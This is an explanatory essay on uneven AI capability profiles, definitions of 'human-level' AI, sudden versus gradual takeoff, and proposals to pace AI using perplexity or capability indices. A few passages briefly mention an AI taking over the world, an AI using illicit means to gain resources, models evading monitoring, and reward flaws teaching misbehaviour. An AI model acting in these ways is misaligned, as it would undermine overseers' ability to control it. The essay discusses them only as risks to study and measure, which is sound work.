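# Would the first human-level AI already be superhuman at most things? Uneven abilities and sudden progress in AI

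## The claim and the debate it belongs to

The first AI system that is at least as good as a person at every skill would probably be far better than a person at most of them. The best-known example comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The review suggests that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough in all circumstances for authorities to allow them, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles.

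The example works because driving requires many skills, such as noticing bicycles, and a car has to be adequate at all of them before it can drive without a human. Suppose engineers get bicycle detection to human level early on, but need another ten years to do the same for some rare and difficult traffic situation. If they keep working on bicycle detection, it can continue to improve during those ten years. By the time the car is at least as good as a human driver at everything, it will be much better than people at detecting bicycles and only equal to them in the difficult situation.

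The same reasoning applies to AI as a whole. If "human-level AI" means a machine that is at least as good as people at everything, the first one would already be much better than people at most things, even though the term suggests rough equality with a person.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to a weekly online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines whose intellect greatly exceeds that of people in virtually every domain. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the group, and in her notes for the first session, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace (2014) cautioned readers about the term "human-level". She wrote that people have many different mental skills. If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each of them, then the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than a human at many, and may strike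 people as "very super-human".

Grace considered a looser definition, under which a human-level machine can compete with a person overall while lacking some human skills, but set it aside as hard to pin down. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a worker, so by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. She cautioned that, under the stricter definition, predictions about what a human-level machine would do may start to come true before any machine meets it.

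AI Impacts repeated the passage in *Human-Level AI* (2014), its reference page on the term, under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman". Grace gave the reasoning most plainly in a short blog post, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). She argued that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many of them will already be far past human level by the time it has the full human set. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She was still objecting to the label, which suggests an AI that competes with humans on an even footing but refers to one that most people would call extremely superhuman.

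The 2018 review presents the same observation, previously a remark about a misleading word, as a possible reason to expect sudden progress. It appears there as "Uneven skills", one of eleven arguments AI Impacts had collected for expecting some sudden jump in progress around the arrival of AGI. If self-driving cars are far better than people at noticing bicycles when the cars become common, bicycle safety might jump at that point. Likewise, when AI can first do a range of tasks as well as people, it will do them much better in some respects, and performance in those respects might jump too.

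A chart accompanies the argument in all these places. Grace drew it for the reading group to show that when a system catches up with people on the last skill, it is already well above human level on most of the others. The caption on the reference page says the first human-level AI "may surpass humans in many ways". The caption in the 2018 review is stronger, describing the first entirely human-level system as "substantially superhuman on most axes", though the text beside it mentions only "some axes".

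The claim that the first human-level AI would be superhuman at "some" things is close to trivial, since it fails only if AI reaches human level on every skill at the same moment. "Most" requires AI to pass people on different skills at widely spaced times, and "substantially" requires its abilities to keep improving after they pass the human level. Grace's drawing is an illustration, not a plot of measurements, so it cannot settle whether either condition holds.

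Other writers have reached similar conclusions. The entry *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* in Arbital, an online reference work, advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it implies a human-style balance of abilities, such as being about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. A philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, takes up Susan Schneider's notion of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. Schneider uses it to criticise the assumption that AI moves in a straight line from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Addressing an audience that mostly expects powerful AI soon, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI's abilities are likely to stay extremely uneven.

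### Axes, profiles and leads

In this debate, an axis is one skill or quality on which an AI system and a person can be compared, such as arithmetic, driving safety or speed. A system's scores on all the axes, compared with human scores, make up its capability profile. Jaggedness, the word in Toner's title, is the common name for a profile that is far above human level on some axes and below it on others. A system that has just become human-level in Grace's sense at least matches people on every axis, but its profile can still be very uneven.

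On an axis where AI is above human level, its lead is the distance between AI and people. A lead can be measured in units of ability, if the axis has sensible ones (crashes per million miles, say), or in years since the crossing time, the date when AI reached human level on that axis. Years are often easier to use. In the AXRP interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace said her group had been trying to work out when machines overtook people at measuring a stretch of time, which meant asking how well professional drummers, among others, can do it in their heads. The tentative answer was the 1660s, with well-adjusted pendulum clocks. Machines therefore have a lead of roughly 360 years at timekeeping, and nobody has to decide how many times better a modern clock is than a drummer. A lead on one axis can be very large and still harmless, as this one is.

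A specialised machine's lead over people belongs in the profile of the first human-level system only if that system has the skill itself or can call on a tool that does. Grace's arithmetic example from 2015 seems right because calculators had outdone people for decades. But according to Philosophical Multicore's newsletter essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), AI could not reliably do arithmetic as late as 2021. That claim is about language models, the text-trained systems behind today's general-purpose AI, which had to acquire the skill separately. They have since gone far beyond arithmetic. By August 2026, according to the essay, AI was answering century-old conjectures every week.

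### Jumps and how to size them

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, ratings in a long-running list of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

The method requires judgement about how to extend the old trend. It also excludes a measure's first rise above zero. The number of scooters of a particular brand goes from none to one on the first day of production, which is in a sense infinitely many years of progress in a single step, but is uninteresting. Whether something counts as a discontinuity can also depend on the measure chosen. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously one in cost-effectiveness.

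Large discontinuities do happen, though not often. In 2021 Grace told AXRP that her group had examined 38 trends and found ten clear cases, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. That proportion can't be applied to technology in general, because the group found its cases by asking people to report likely jumps, and several of the trends were different measures of the same technology. Some inventions that are known for causing sudden change did not qualify. Penicillin was much better than earlier remedies for syphilis, but Grace found no discontinuity in the trends for which she could get data. She said the treatment used just before it already worked remarkably well and was less harsh than others doctors had tried, such as mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

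### Three claims that people run together

People usually frame this debate in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff might last decades or days. People use "fast" and "sudden" almost interchangeably to describe it, and so take the argument from uneven skills as support for both. It helps to distinguish three claims.

In 2014 and 2015, Grace claimed that when AI reaches human level in the last ability, it will already be far above human level in most others. This claim describes AI's abilities at a single moment, so it could be true even if every ability had improved at a steady rate for fifty years.

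The claim that there will be a discontinuity is about how some measure changes over time, and it needs an extra step. In the bicycle example, the cars' ability to notice bicycles may rise smoothly throughout. Road safety might jump, but only because the cars are already far ahead of human drivers when they replace them. AI Impacts accepts the first claim and doubts the second. Its reference page, last updated in 2022, still says the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman, while the 2018 review considers the argument for a jump successfully countered unless a further reason turns up.

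Speed, the last of the three, is how much changes per year. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook from a French AI safety centre, separates speed from continuity. It describes continuity as a matter of surprise, so a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can contain breakthroughs that nobody foresaw. For example, a measure that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which is very fast, but there is no discontinuity because a forecaster would expect each doubling from the previous ones. Computing power has grown in broadly this way. By contrast, suppose a measure grows by 1 per cent a year until one invention adds 20 per cent. That is a discontinuity, because about eighteen years of progress arrive at once, but the field still looks slow to outsiders.

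Another argument in the AI Impacts review shows why the distinction is needed for AI in particular. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each advance makes the next one quicker. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might feel like one if the growth rate were high enough. Grace told AXRP that if such a loop went from nothing to very fast, AI's ability to contribute to AI research must already have jumped. She therefore treats progress before AI becomes a real help in building AI separately from progress afterwards, and her group's work on discontinuities is mostly about the earlier period.

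The profile claim also makes it hard to say how long takeoff lasts, because the answer depends on when one starts measuring. If Grace is right, AI will already be far better than people at most things by the time it is at least as good as them at everything. Takeoff measured from that point would look short even if no single ability had ever grown unusually quickly, because much of the transition would already be over. The same history might look like a transition of several decades if measured from when AI first passes people at a few important things.

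A sudden jump in AI progress would give developers and governments less warning. It could also give one developer a lead that others don't have time to close, which AI Impacts calls a decisive strategic advantage. If progress is gradual, as CeSIA argues, people can test safety measures on weaker systems with more confidence that the measures will work on stronger ones.

The worry about a single winner led Grace to collect the arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) opens with the question of whether advanced AI will let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. Grace thought a takeover was possible without a sudden jump in anything, but less likely. She found none of the arguments she had gathered for a jump that compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the matter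 still gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability.

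## What "human-level" can mean

When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AI had met some older definitions of AGI several years earlier, but still lacked abilities that other definitions treat as essential. Grace's claim has the same problem, because whether the first human-level AI would be superhuman at most things depends on what counts as human-level. People use at least four different standards.

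### Four standards

Grace uses the all-skills standard, under which a system must at least match people at every relevant skill. Her claim nearly follows from this standard, because a system qualifies only once its worst skill reaches human level.

When an AI counts as human-level then depends on which skills are "relevant". Adding a skill to the list can delay that date but never bring it forward, and any delay gives the AI's other skills time to get further ahead of humans. AI Impacts would leave some things off the list, such as whether an AI looks human, which few people care about. A few customers may always prefer a human waiter, which on a strict count would keep AI below human level forever, even though it would make little practical difference. One could also limit the list to skills with economic value, or to those needed for AI research. With a shorter list, a system can qualify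 sooner and is less certain to be far ahead of humans when it does.

Suppose instead that a system only has to match people on average, so its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Say a typical person scores 100 points on each of ten skills. A system that scores 110 on nine skills and 10 on the last also averages 100, and it is better than a typical person at nearly everything. But a system could also average 100 by scoring 190 on one skill and 90 on the other nine, which would make it better than a typical person at only one. Any uneven system that just reaches the human average must be above human level at something, but it need not be above human level at most things, let alone far above.

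An average also needs a common scale, and no obvious one exists. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, so if the score measures speed, arithmetic outweighs every other ability and a calculator counts as superhuman on average. Musser's article separates how general a system is from how good it is, which this kind of average mixes up. The first large language models, for example, were general though barely articulate, while pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow.

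A more practical test is whether an employer would choose the machine over a person for a job. Grace called this standard "competitive with a human" and set it aside because even a microscope might meet it. A machine can be worth as much as a person without having any of the traits that make human-level AI interesting. AI Impacts mentions agency, superior cognitive abilities and a tendency to put people out of work and shape the future as such traits.

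Under the job standard, it is unclear whether the claim holds. If a buyer chooses a machine for the job, its strengths outweigh its weaknesses for that buyer, but we can infer little about how many strengths it has. Even within a single occupation, it need not have the human mix of skills. Go programs that could beat the world's best players had a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit. The blind spot didn't matter in ordinary games because the programs were strong enough elsewhere.

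The last standard, "high-level machine intelligence", comes from surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022. It is met when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, even if no one had adopted them.

That is close to the all-skills standard with a cost requirement added, so Grace's reasoning still applies. The cost requirement makes the effect stronger. If a machine matches human translators this year but is too expensive to run for another three, it does not meet the standard until then, and its translations may keep improving in the meantime.

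But the survey definition is about tasks, and a machine can outdo people at a task while lacking a skill that people use for it, as the Go programs did. The definition also refers to machines in the plural, so a large collection of specialised machines could meet it even if no single one could do all the tasks. So under the survey definition, the claim holds for most tasks, but not necessarily for most skills or for any one AI.

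### Which person, at what price and how fast

None of these standards specifies which people to compare AI with. CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. Few people can read an X-ray at all, so CheXNet was better at this task than practically everyone alive. It was also better than most of the four experts, but not better than the best one.

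A system that only just beats the median person at every skill would meet the all-skills standard, but it would be more of an all-rounder than most people, because hardly anyone is at least average at everything. If ten abilities were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, it would be one person in eleven.

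"Human-level" can mean matching the best person at each skill. No person has ever met this standard, since the best mathematician and the best cook are different people. A system that only just met it would still be far better than any one person at most things. This alone can explain part of why Grace's claim is surprising, even if none of the system's skills advanced faster than the others.

AI Impacts also distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any price from AI that can do it for what a person would cost. The first is enough to raise questions about how people will react to it, or whether it would use illicit means to get resources. The second is the one that matters for jobs, economic growth and the legitimate use of AI to speed up AI development.

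The time between AI matching people at any cost and matching them at human cost might be short. AI Impacts observed that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, though it warned that an early human-level system might also be much slower. Some cost differences since then have been larger. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model did well enough to compete with people on a set of visual puzzles, scoring 87.5 per cent, but it cost about $3,000 a puzzle, roughly 600 times the $5 or so it cost to have a person solve one.

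Whether a system is judged to be ahead of a person can depend on whether speed counts. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first took up the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, but did it faster. By that account, Astra has a clear lead over Goertzel if speed is one of the axes, and no lead otherwise.

### DeepMind's levels and its ten faculties

Researchers at Google DeepMind have twice tried to turn these choices into explicit rules. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, grades AI systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system is at or above the 90th. The levels above these are "Exceptional", formerly "Virtuoso", and "Superhuman". The percentiles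 cover only people who have the relevant skill, so the paper compares a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The system must be able to learn new skills but doesn't have to perform physical tasks. The paper rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging overall, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. It expected systems to be better at some tasks than others, and suggested that the order in which they gain abilities could affect safety. For example, an AI that knew a lot about chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

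Whether Grace's claim holds depends on how many tasks "most" requires in Morris and colleagues' definition of Competent AGI. Suppose there are 100 tasks and AI reaches the bar on them one at a time. If "most" means 51, the first Competent AGI qualifies when it reaches the bar on its 51st task. It can be far ahead on no more than 50 tasks at that moment, so it cannot be far ahead on most of them. If "most" means 90, it could be far ahead on as many as 89. Morris and colleagues do not specify the number, so the claim could be true or false under their scheme.

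DeepMind's more recent scheme is closer to the all-skills standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

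To test a system, researchers would give it and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. An independent party would audit the tasks, which would be kept private so that the system could not have seen the answers in training. The people would be demographically representative adults with at least a secondary education, a broader group than the skilled adults in the earlier scheme. For each faculty, the researchers would calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms.

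Burnell and colleagues give three examples of what might come out:

- A system below the median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample at everything, though the authors would want further scrutiny before concluding much from it.

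They would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware. They would also test the whole system with its built-in tools. An AI that can use a calculator would then get credit for the calculator's arithmetic, although they concede this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed one.

The framework is a good way to check whether a system has reached human level in every faculty. It is less useful for assessing Grace's claim, because a percentile stops rising once a system beats everyone in the sample, so a machine slightly better than the best person gets the same score as one a thousand times better. Each faculty score also combines many abilities, so a system could be above the median on memory overall while failing at one kind of memory. Some faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, don't yet have good tests, and the profiles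 in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

### Consequences that arrive early

As Grace warns, predictions about human-level AI may come true before AI reaches human level at every skill, because each prediction depends on only some skills. An AI that does AI research has to write code and design experiments, but it does not have to cut hair. Because research skills are part of the full list, AI must reach human level at them by the time it does so at the full list, and it could do so many years earlier.

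Even that date may be too late a warning, since an AI can make up for a missing skill with a strong one. A system with poor judgement about which research ideas are promising might get by if it could easily try them all. Or the step that still needs a person could delay everything else. But AI's lack of a human skill is reassuring only if the consequence in question depends on that skill.

AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser with haircuts that are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. If that disqualifies it from being human-level, AI could replace everyone in every occupation without human-level AI ever having existed. Such AI would fail both the all-skills standard and the survey definition, which requires the work to be better as well as cheaper.

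### One number for a whole profile

Another approach is to measure AI with a single number instead of a list of skills. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. To measure how smart a model is, they favoured perplexity, their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

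Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To get the log-perplexity, also called the loss, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, takes its logarithm, averages over the whole text and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

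N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this is the number to track. He thinks most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data.

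OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A single number makes this sort of change in speed easy to see. It can also be used to compare companies' models if the companies use the same test text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Microsoft did when it reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models.

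It is much harder to tell from the score which abilities a model has. Pachocki reported that when OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but said he did not know what they would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz thought the lower score might not have caused the mathematical breakthrough, since everything about the models tends to improve together.

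He also pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress in those years came from training after that stage, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

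Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with a capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI, a research organisation. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news story about the reply, gives his numbers for four OpenAI models:

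| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also thought that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to misbehave.

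Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how perplexity could be manipulated. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. They thought auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. They also found it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, which is a more serious problem for a limit on how far AI may exceed people. They still favoured the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

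OpenAI and Anthropic agree more on this than the exchange might suggest. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki had conceded at the start. For example, perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and does not correspond to any task people care about. Text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and as models approach that limit, small improvements in the score may go with large leaps in ability.

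Kaplan's index is better at ranking finished models, but it is still one number. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical model places AI systems and benchmarks on the same scale, so a system's results on any subset of the tests yield an overall score. Two systems with different strengths can get the same score, just as two systems with opposite strengths and weaknesses could both match the human average.

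Perplexity alone cannot show which of a system's abilities have passed the human level. It could if all abilities rose in lockstep, because researchers could then work out once which score matches human level on each ability. But two models with almost the same perplexity can have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Perplexity also has no point that stands for human level in general. If people tried to predict the next token of OpenAI's code, their score would show only how good people are at predicting code. A limit on how far AI may exceed people therefore needs to include comparisons on particular abilities.

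Kaplan's alternative partly does this. Besides overall capability after training, he wants developers to track how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers can measure both without first deciding whether AI has reached human level. Similarly, in OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Brockman would let a developer past the first limit mainly on evidence that people can still monitor its models.

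## Why the last skill to reach human level decides the result

Under the all-skills standard, the last skill to reach human level decides how long AI's other skills have had to improve since they passed people. Grace's claim rests on four premises:

- People have many different skills, so there are many axes to compare.
- AI reaches human level on these axes at different times.
- AI keeps improving on an axis after it has passed people there.
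- A system counts as human-level only if it at least matches people on every axis.

For the first human-level AI to be superhuman at most things, AI must reach human level at different skills at times that are far enough apart, and it must keep improving at each skill afterward. Grace assumed in 2015 that skills develop independently, but this isn't necessary. If AI stopped improving at each skill as soon as it matched people, the first human-level system would only match people at every skill.

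In the driving example from AI Impacts, a system needs only a minimum level of each ability. If the minimum for the hardest ability is below human level, the system can drive sooner and has a smaller lead over humans in its other abilities.

### A model with five skills

A small model shows how much depends on the last skill. It is only an illustration, with invented dates and steady growth. Let tᵢ be the crossing time on axis i, and gᵢ the amount of ability AI gains on that axis each year afterwards. Human level arrives at T, the largest of the tᵢ, and at that moment:

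lead on axis i = gᵢ × (T − tᵢ)

The part in brackets is the lead in years. Suppose AI passes people at four skills between 2020 and 2027, and at the fifth in either 2035 or 2028.

| Skill | Crossing time | Lead if the last crossing is in 2035 | Lead if the last crossing is in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 15 years | 8 years |
| B | 2023 | 12 years | 5 years |
| C | 2025 | 10 years | 3 years |
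| D | 2027 | 8 years | 1 year |
| E | 2035 or 2028 | 0 | 0 |

If a "substantial" lead means four years or more, the system has a substantial lead on four of the five skills in the first case but only two in the second. The claim that it is far ahead on most skills is therefore true only in the first case, even though AI's progress on skills A to D is the same in both.

Whether the claim holds for "most" skills depends only on the date of the last crossing and the halfway date, when AI has passed people at just over half of the skills. Here the halfway date is 2025, when AI passes people at the third skill. The last crossing comes ten years later in one case and three years later in the other, and the claim is true for any threshold up to that gap.

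Removing skill E from the list has an even larger effect than bringing it forward. Human level then arrives in 2027, when the four remaining skills have leads of seven, four, two and zero years, so only half have a substantial lead.

Measuring leads in years can also give a wrong impression of how uneven a system is. Suppose all progress after 2020 ran twice as fast. In the case that ended in 2035, the last crossing would come in mid-2027 and the leads would shrink to 7.5, 6, 5, 4 and 0 years. But AI would gain twice as much ability in each year, so the leads in ability would be the same.

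Measuring leads in ability directly would be better than measuring them in years, but few axes have suitable units, while a year means the same thing on every axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reviews the usual candidates. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who scores 4. Chess-style ratings indicate the chance of winning, but equal steps in rating need not be equal steps in ability.

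### Longer lists and shared causes

The more skills there are on the list, the later the last one tends to reach human level. Suppose the crossing times are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, so that about two-thirds fall within five years of the average date. With ten skills, the last will cross on average 7.7 years after the average date. With a hundred, it will cross on average 12.5 years after. These figures are also the average leads, because a skill's lead is the last date minus its own crossing date.

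The crossings are unlikely to be independent, since many things speed up or delay all of AI at once. A chip shortage, for example, might delay every crossing by two years, including the last, leaving the leads unchanged. Only causes that affect some skills and not others change the leads.

If the crossing times have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the differences between skills have a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.75), or 2.5 years. The average leads are then half as long:

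| Number of skills | Correlation between crossing times | Average lead | Share of skills with a lead of four years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.7 years | 72% |
| 100 | 0 | 12.5 years | 94% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 3.8 years | 46% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 6.3 years | 80% |

With ten correlated skills, the claim narrowly fails at a threshold of four years.

A bell curve may also place the last skill's arrival too early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that AI might master calculus before it can drive, or automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. If physical skills are on the list, one or two of them could come long after everything else. That delay would add the same number of years to AI's lead in every other skill.

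### How far apart the crossings are

A very large gap in ability can correspond to a short gap in time. METR, which tests AI systems, measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the AI can complete about half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for software and reasoning tasks were doubling every two to six months, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

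A hundredfold difference is between six and seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the domain that is behind would reach the same horizon just over two years later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandfold gap is ten doublings, or a little over three years at that rate. If the horizon in a domain doubled only every two years, ten doublings would take twenty years. So the longest leads should come from skills that improve slowly, as well as from those that start far behind.

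AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which might suggest that they will reach human level at different skills at around the same time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 and found an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks. Later models are better at almost everything, which inflates the figure. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from a set of five benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.71. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a lower average, 0.56, from earlier work.

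These figures show whether a system that is better than other AI systems at one test is also better at another. They do not show when AI passes people, so it would be a mistake to use them as the correlation in the model. Suppose every AI system scores exactly 40 points higher on a vocabulary test than on a map-reading test, neither test has a maximum score, and people score 80 on both. The AI scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated. But if both scores rise by ten points a year, AI will pass people at map-reading four years after it passes them at vocabulary.

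Training that improves all skills together therefore doesn't by itself close the gaps between AI's strengths and weaknesses. It may even support Grace's claim. If the work that brings map-reading up to human level also improves vocabulary, AI's vocabulary will keep moving further ahead of people's even if nobody works on it.

Skills do not always rise together. In Krakauer's data, a single common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models on four benchmarks in the year from March 2023. The share fell to 64 per cent after September 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a change. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large common factor and a possible second one, which separated out models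 that were good at carrying out tasks as agents but comparatively poor at vision and mathematics.

### Skills that cannot go much beyond human level

On some axes, people are close to the best possible performance. Most adults can read a clearly printed word aloud correctly almost every time, and anyone who has practised noughts and crosses can avoid losing. AI can match people at these tasks but can't do much better, except in speed, which is a separate axis.

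On an axis like this, AI's lead in ability stays near zero even as its lead in years grows. Suppose skills A and B have such a ceiling in the five-skill example, where the last skill reaches human level in 2035. By then, AI has been at human level on both for more than a decade, but it is far better than people at only two of the five skills, C and D, so the claim fails.

Many important skills don't have a ceiling near human level, though it is unclear how many do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) looked for principled arguments that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people and found none. Its clearest example of AI improving past that point is chess, where the best programs reached a rating of 3643 in 2024, 27 years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match. No human has reached 2900, but the difference is only a rough guide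 because people and programs play in separate rating pools.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for groups of AI systems working together. They list several advantages that grow with computing power, including faster thinking, a larger working memory and the ability to copy a system along with everything it has learned. The human level has no special importance in these areas because it reflects the limits of the brain.

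AI's score on a test can stop rising while the ability being tested keeps improving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among the tests on which AI has passed experts, with a score of 87.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The curve Krakauer fitted to scores on the Diamond version of GPQA levels off at 92 per cent. If that is right, AI's measured lead could grow by only about four more points, however much better it became at science. Such curves give only a rough estimate of the ceiling, though, and the one for a coding test levels off at an impossible 104 per cent.

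### Effort aimed at the weakest skill

The model treats crossing times as fixed, but developers can choose what to work on. Ide and Talamàs (2026) write in *The Turing Valley* that developers increasingly want to remove jaggedness and build AI that performs well on all kinds of tasks. If they succeed, the last skill will reach human level sooner. They may also move researchers and computing power away from skills that are already strong, which would slow growth there. Both effects would shorten the stronger skills' leads.

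How strong the incentive is depends on what developers are trying to maximise. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored AI systems in ten cognitive domains, with 100 per cent standing for a proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 averaged 57 per cent, although it scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strengths hide a weakness like this, and uses a more general formula:

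Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. Lower values of p penalise low scores more heavily, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. That extreme corresponds to the all-skills standard, under which only progress at the weakest skill counts. Fourati's own measure averages the results for p between −1 and 1, and gives GPT-5 a score of only 24 per cent.

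If a developer raised GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30 per cent and changed nothing else, its plain average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean (the case where p is 0) would rise from zero to about 54 per cent. A developer who wants an all-round system therefore has a strong reason to work on the worst skill first.

A developer who wants a useful product may not fix an AI's weakest skill. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may take in a whole codebase as text every time someone uses it. They argue that this is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. But as long as customers find it good enough, developers have less reason to fix the underlying weakness, so the last skill may take longer to reach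 human level.

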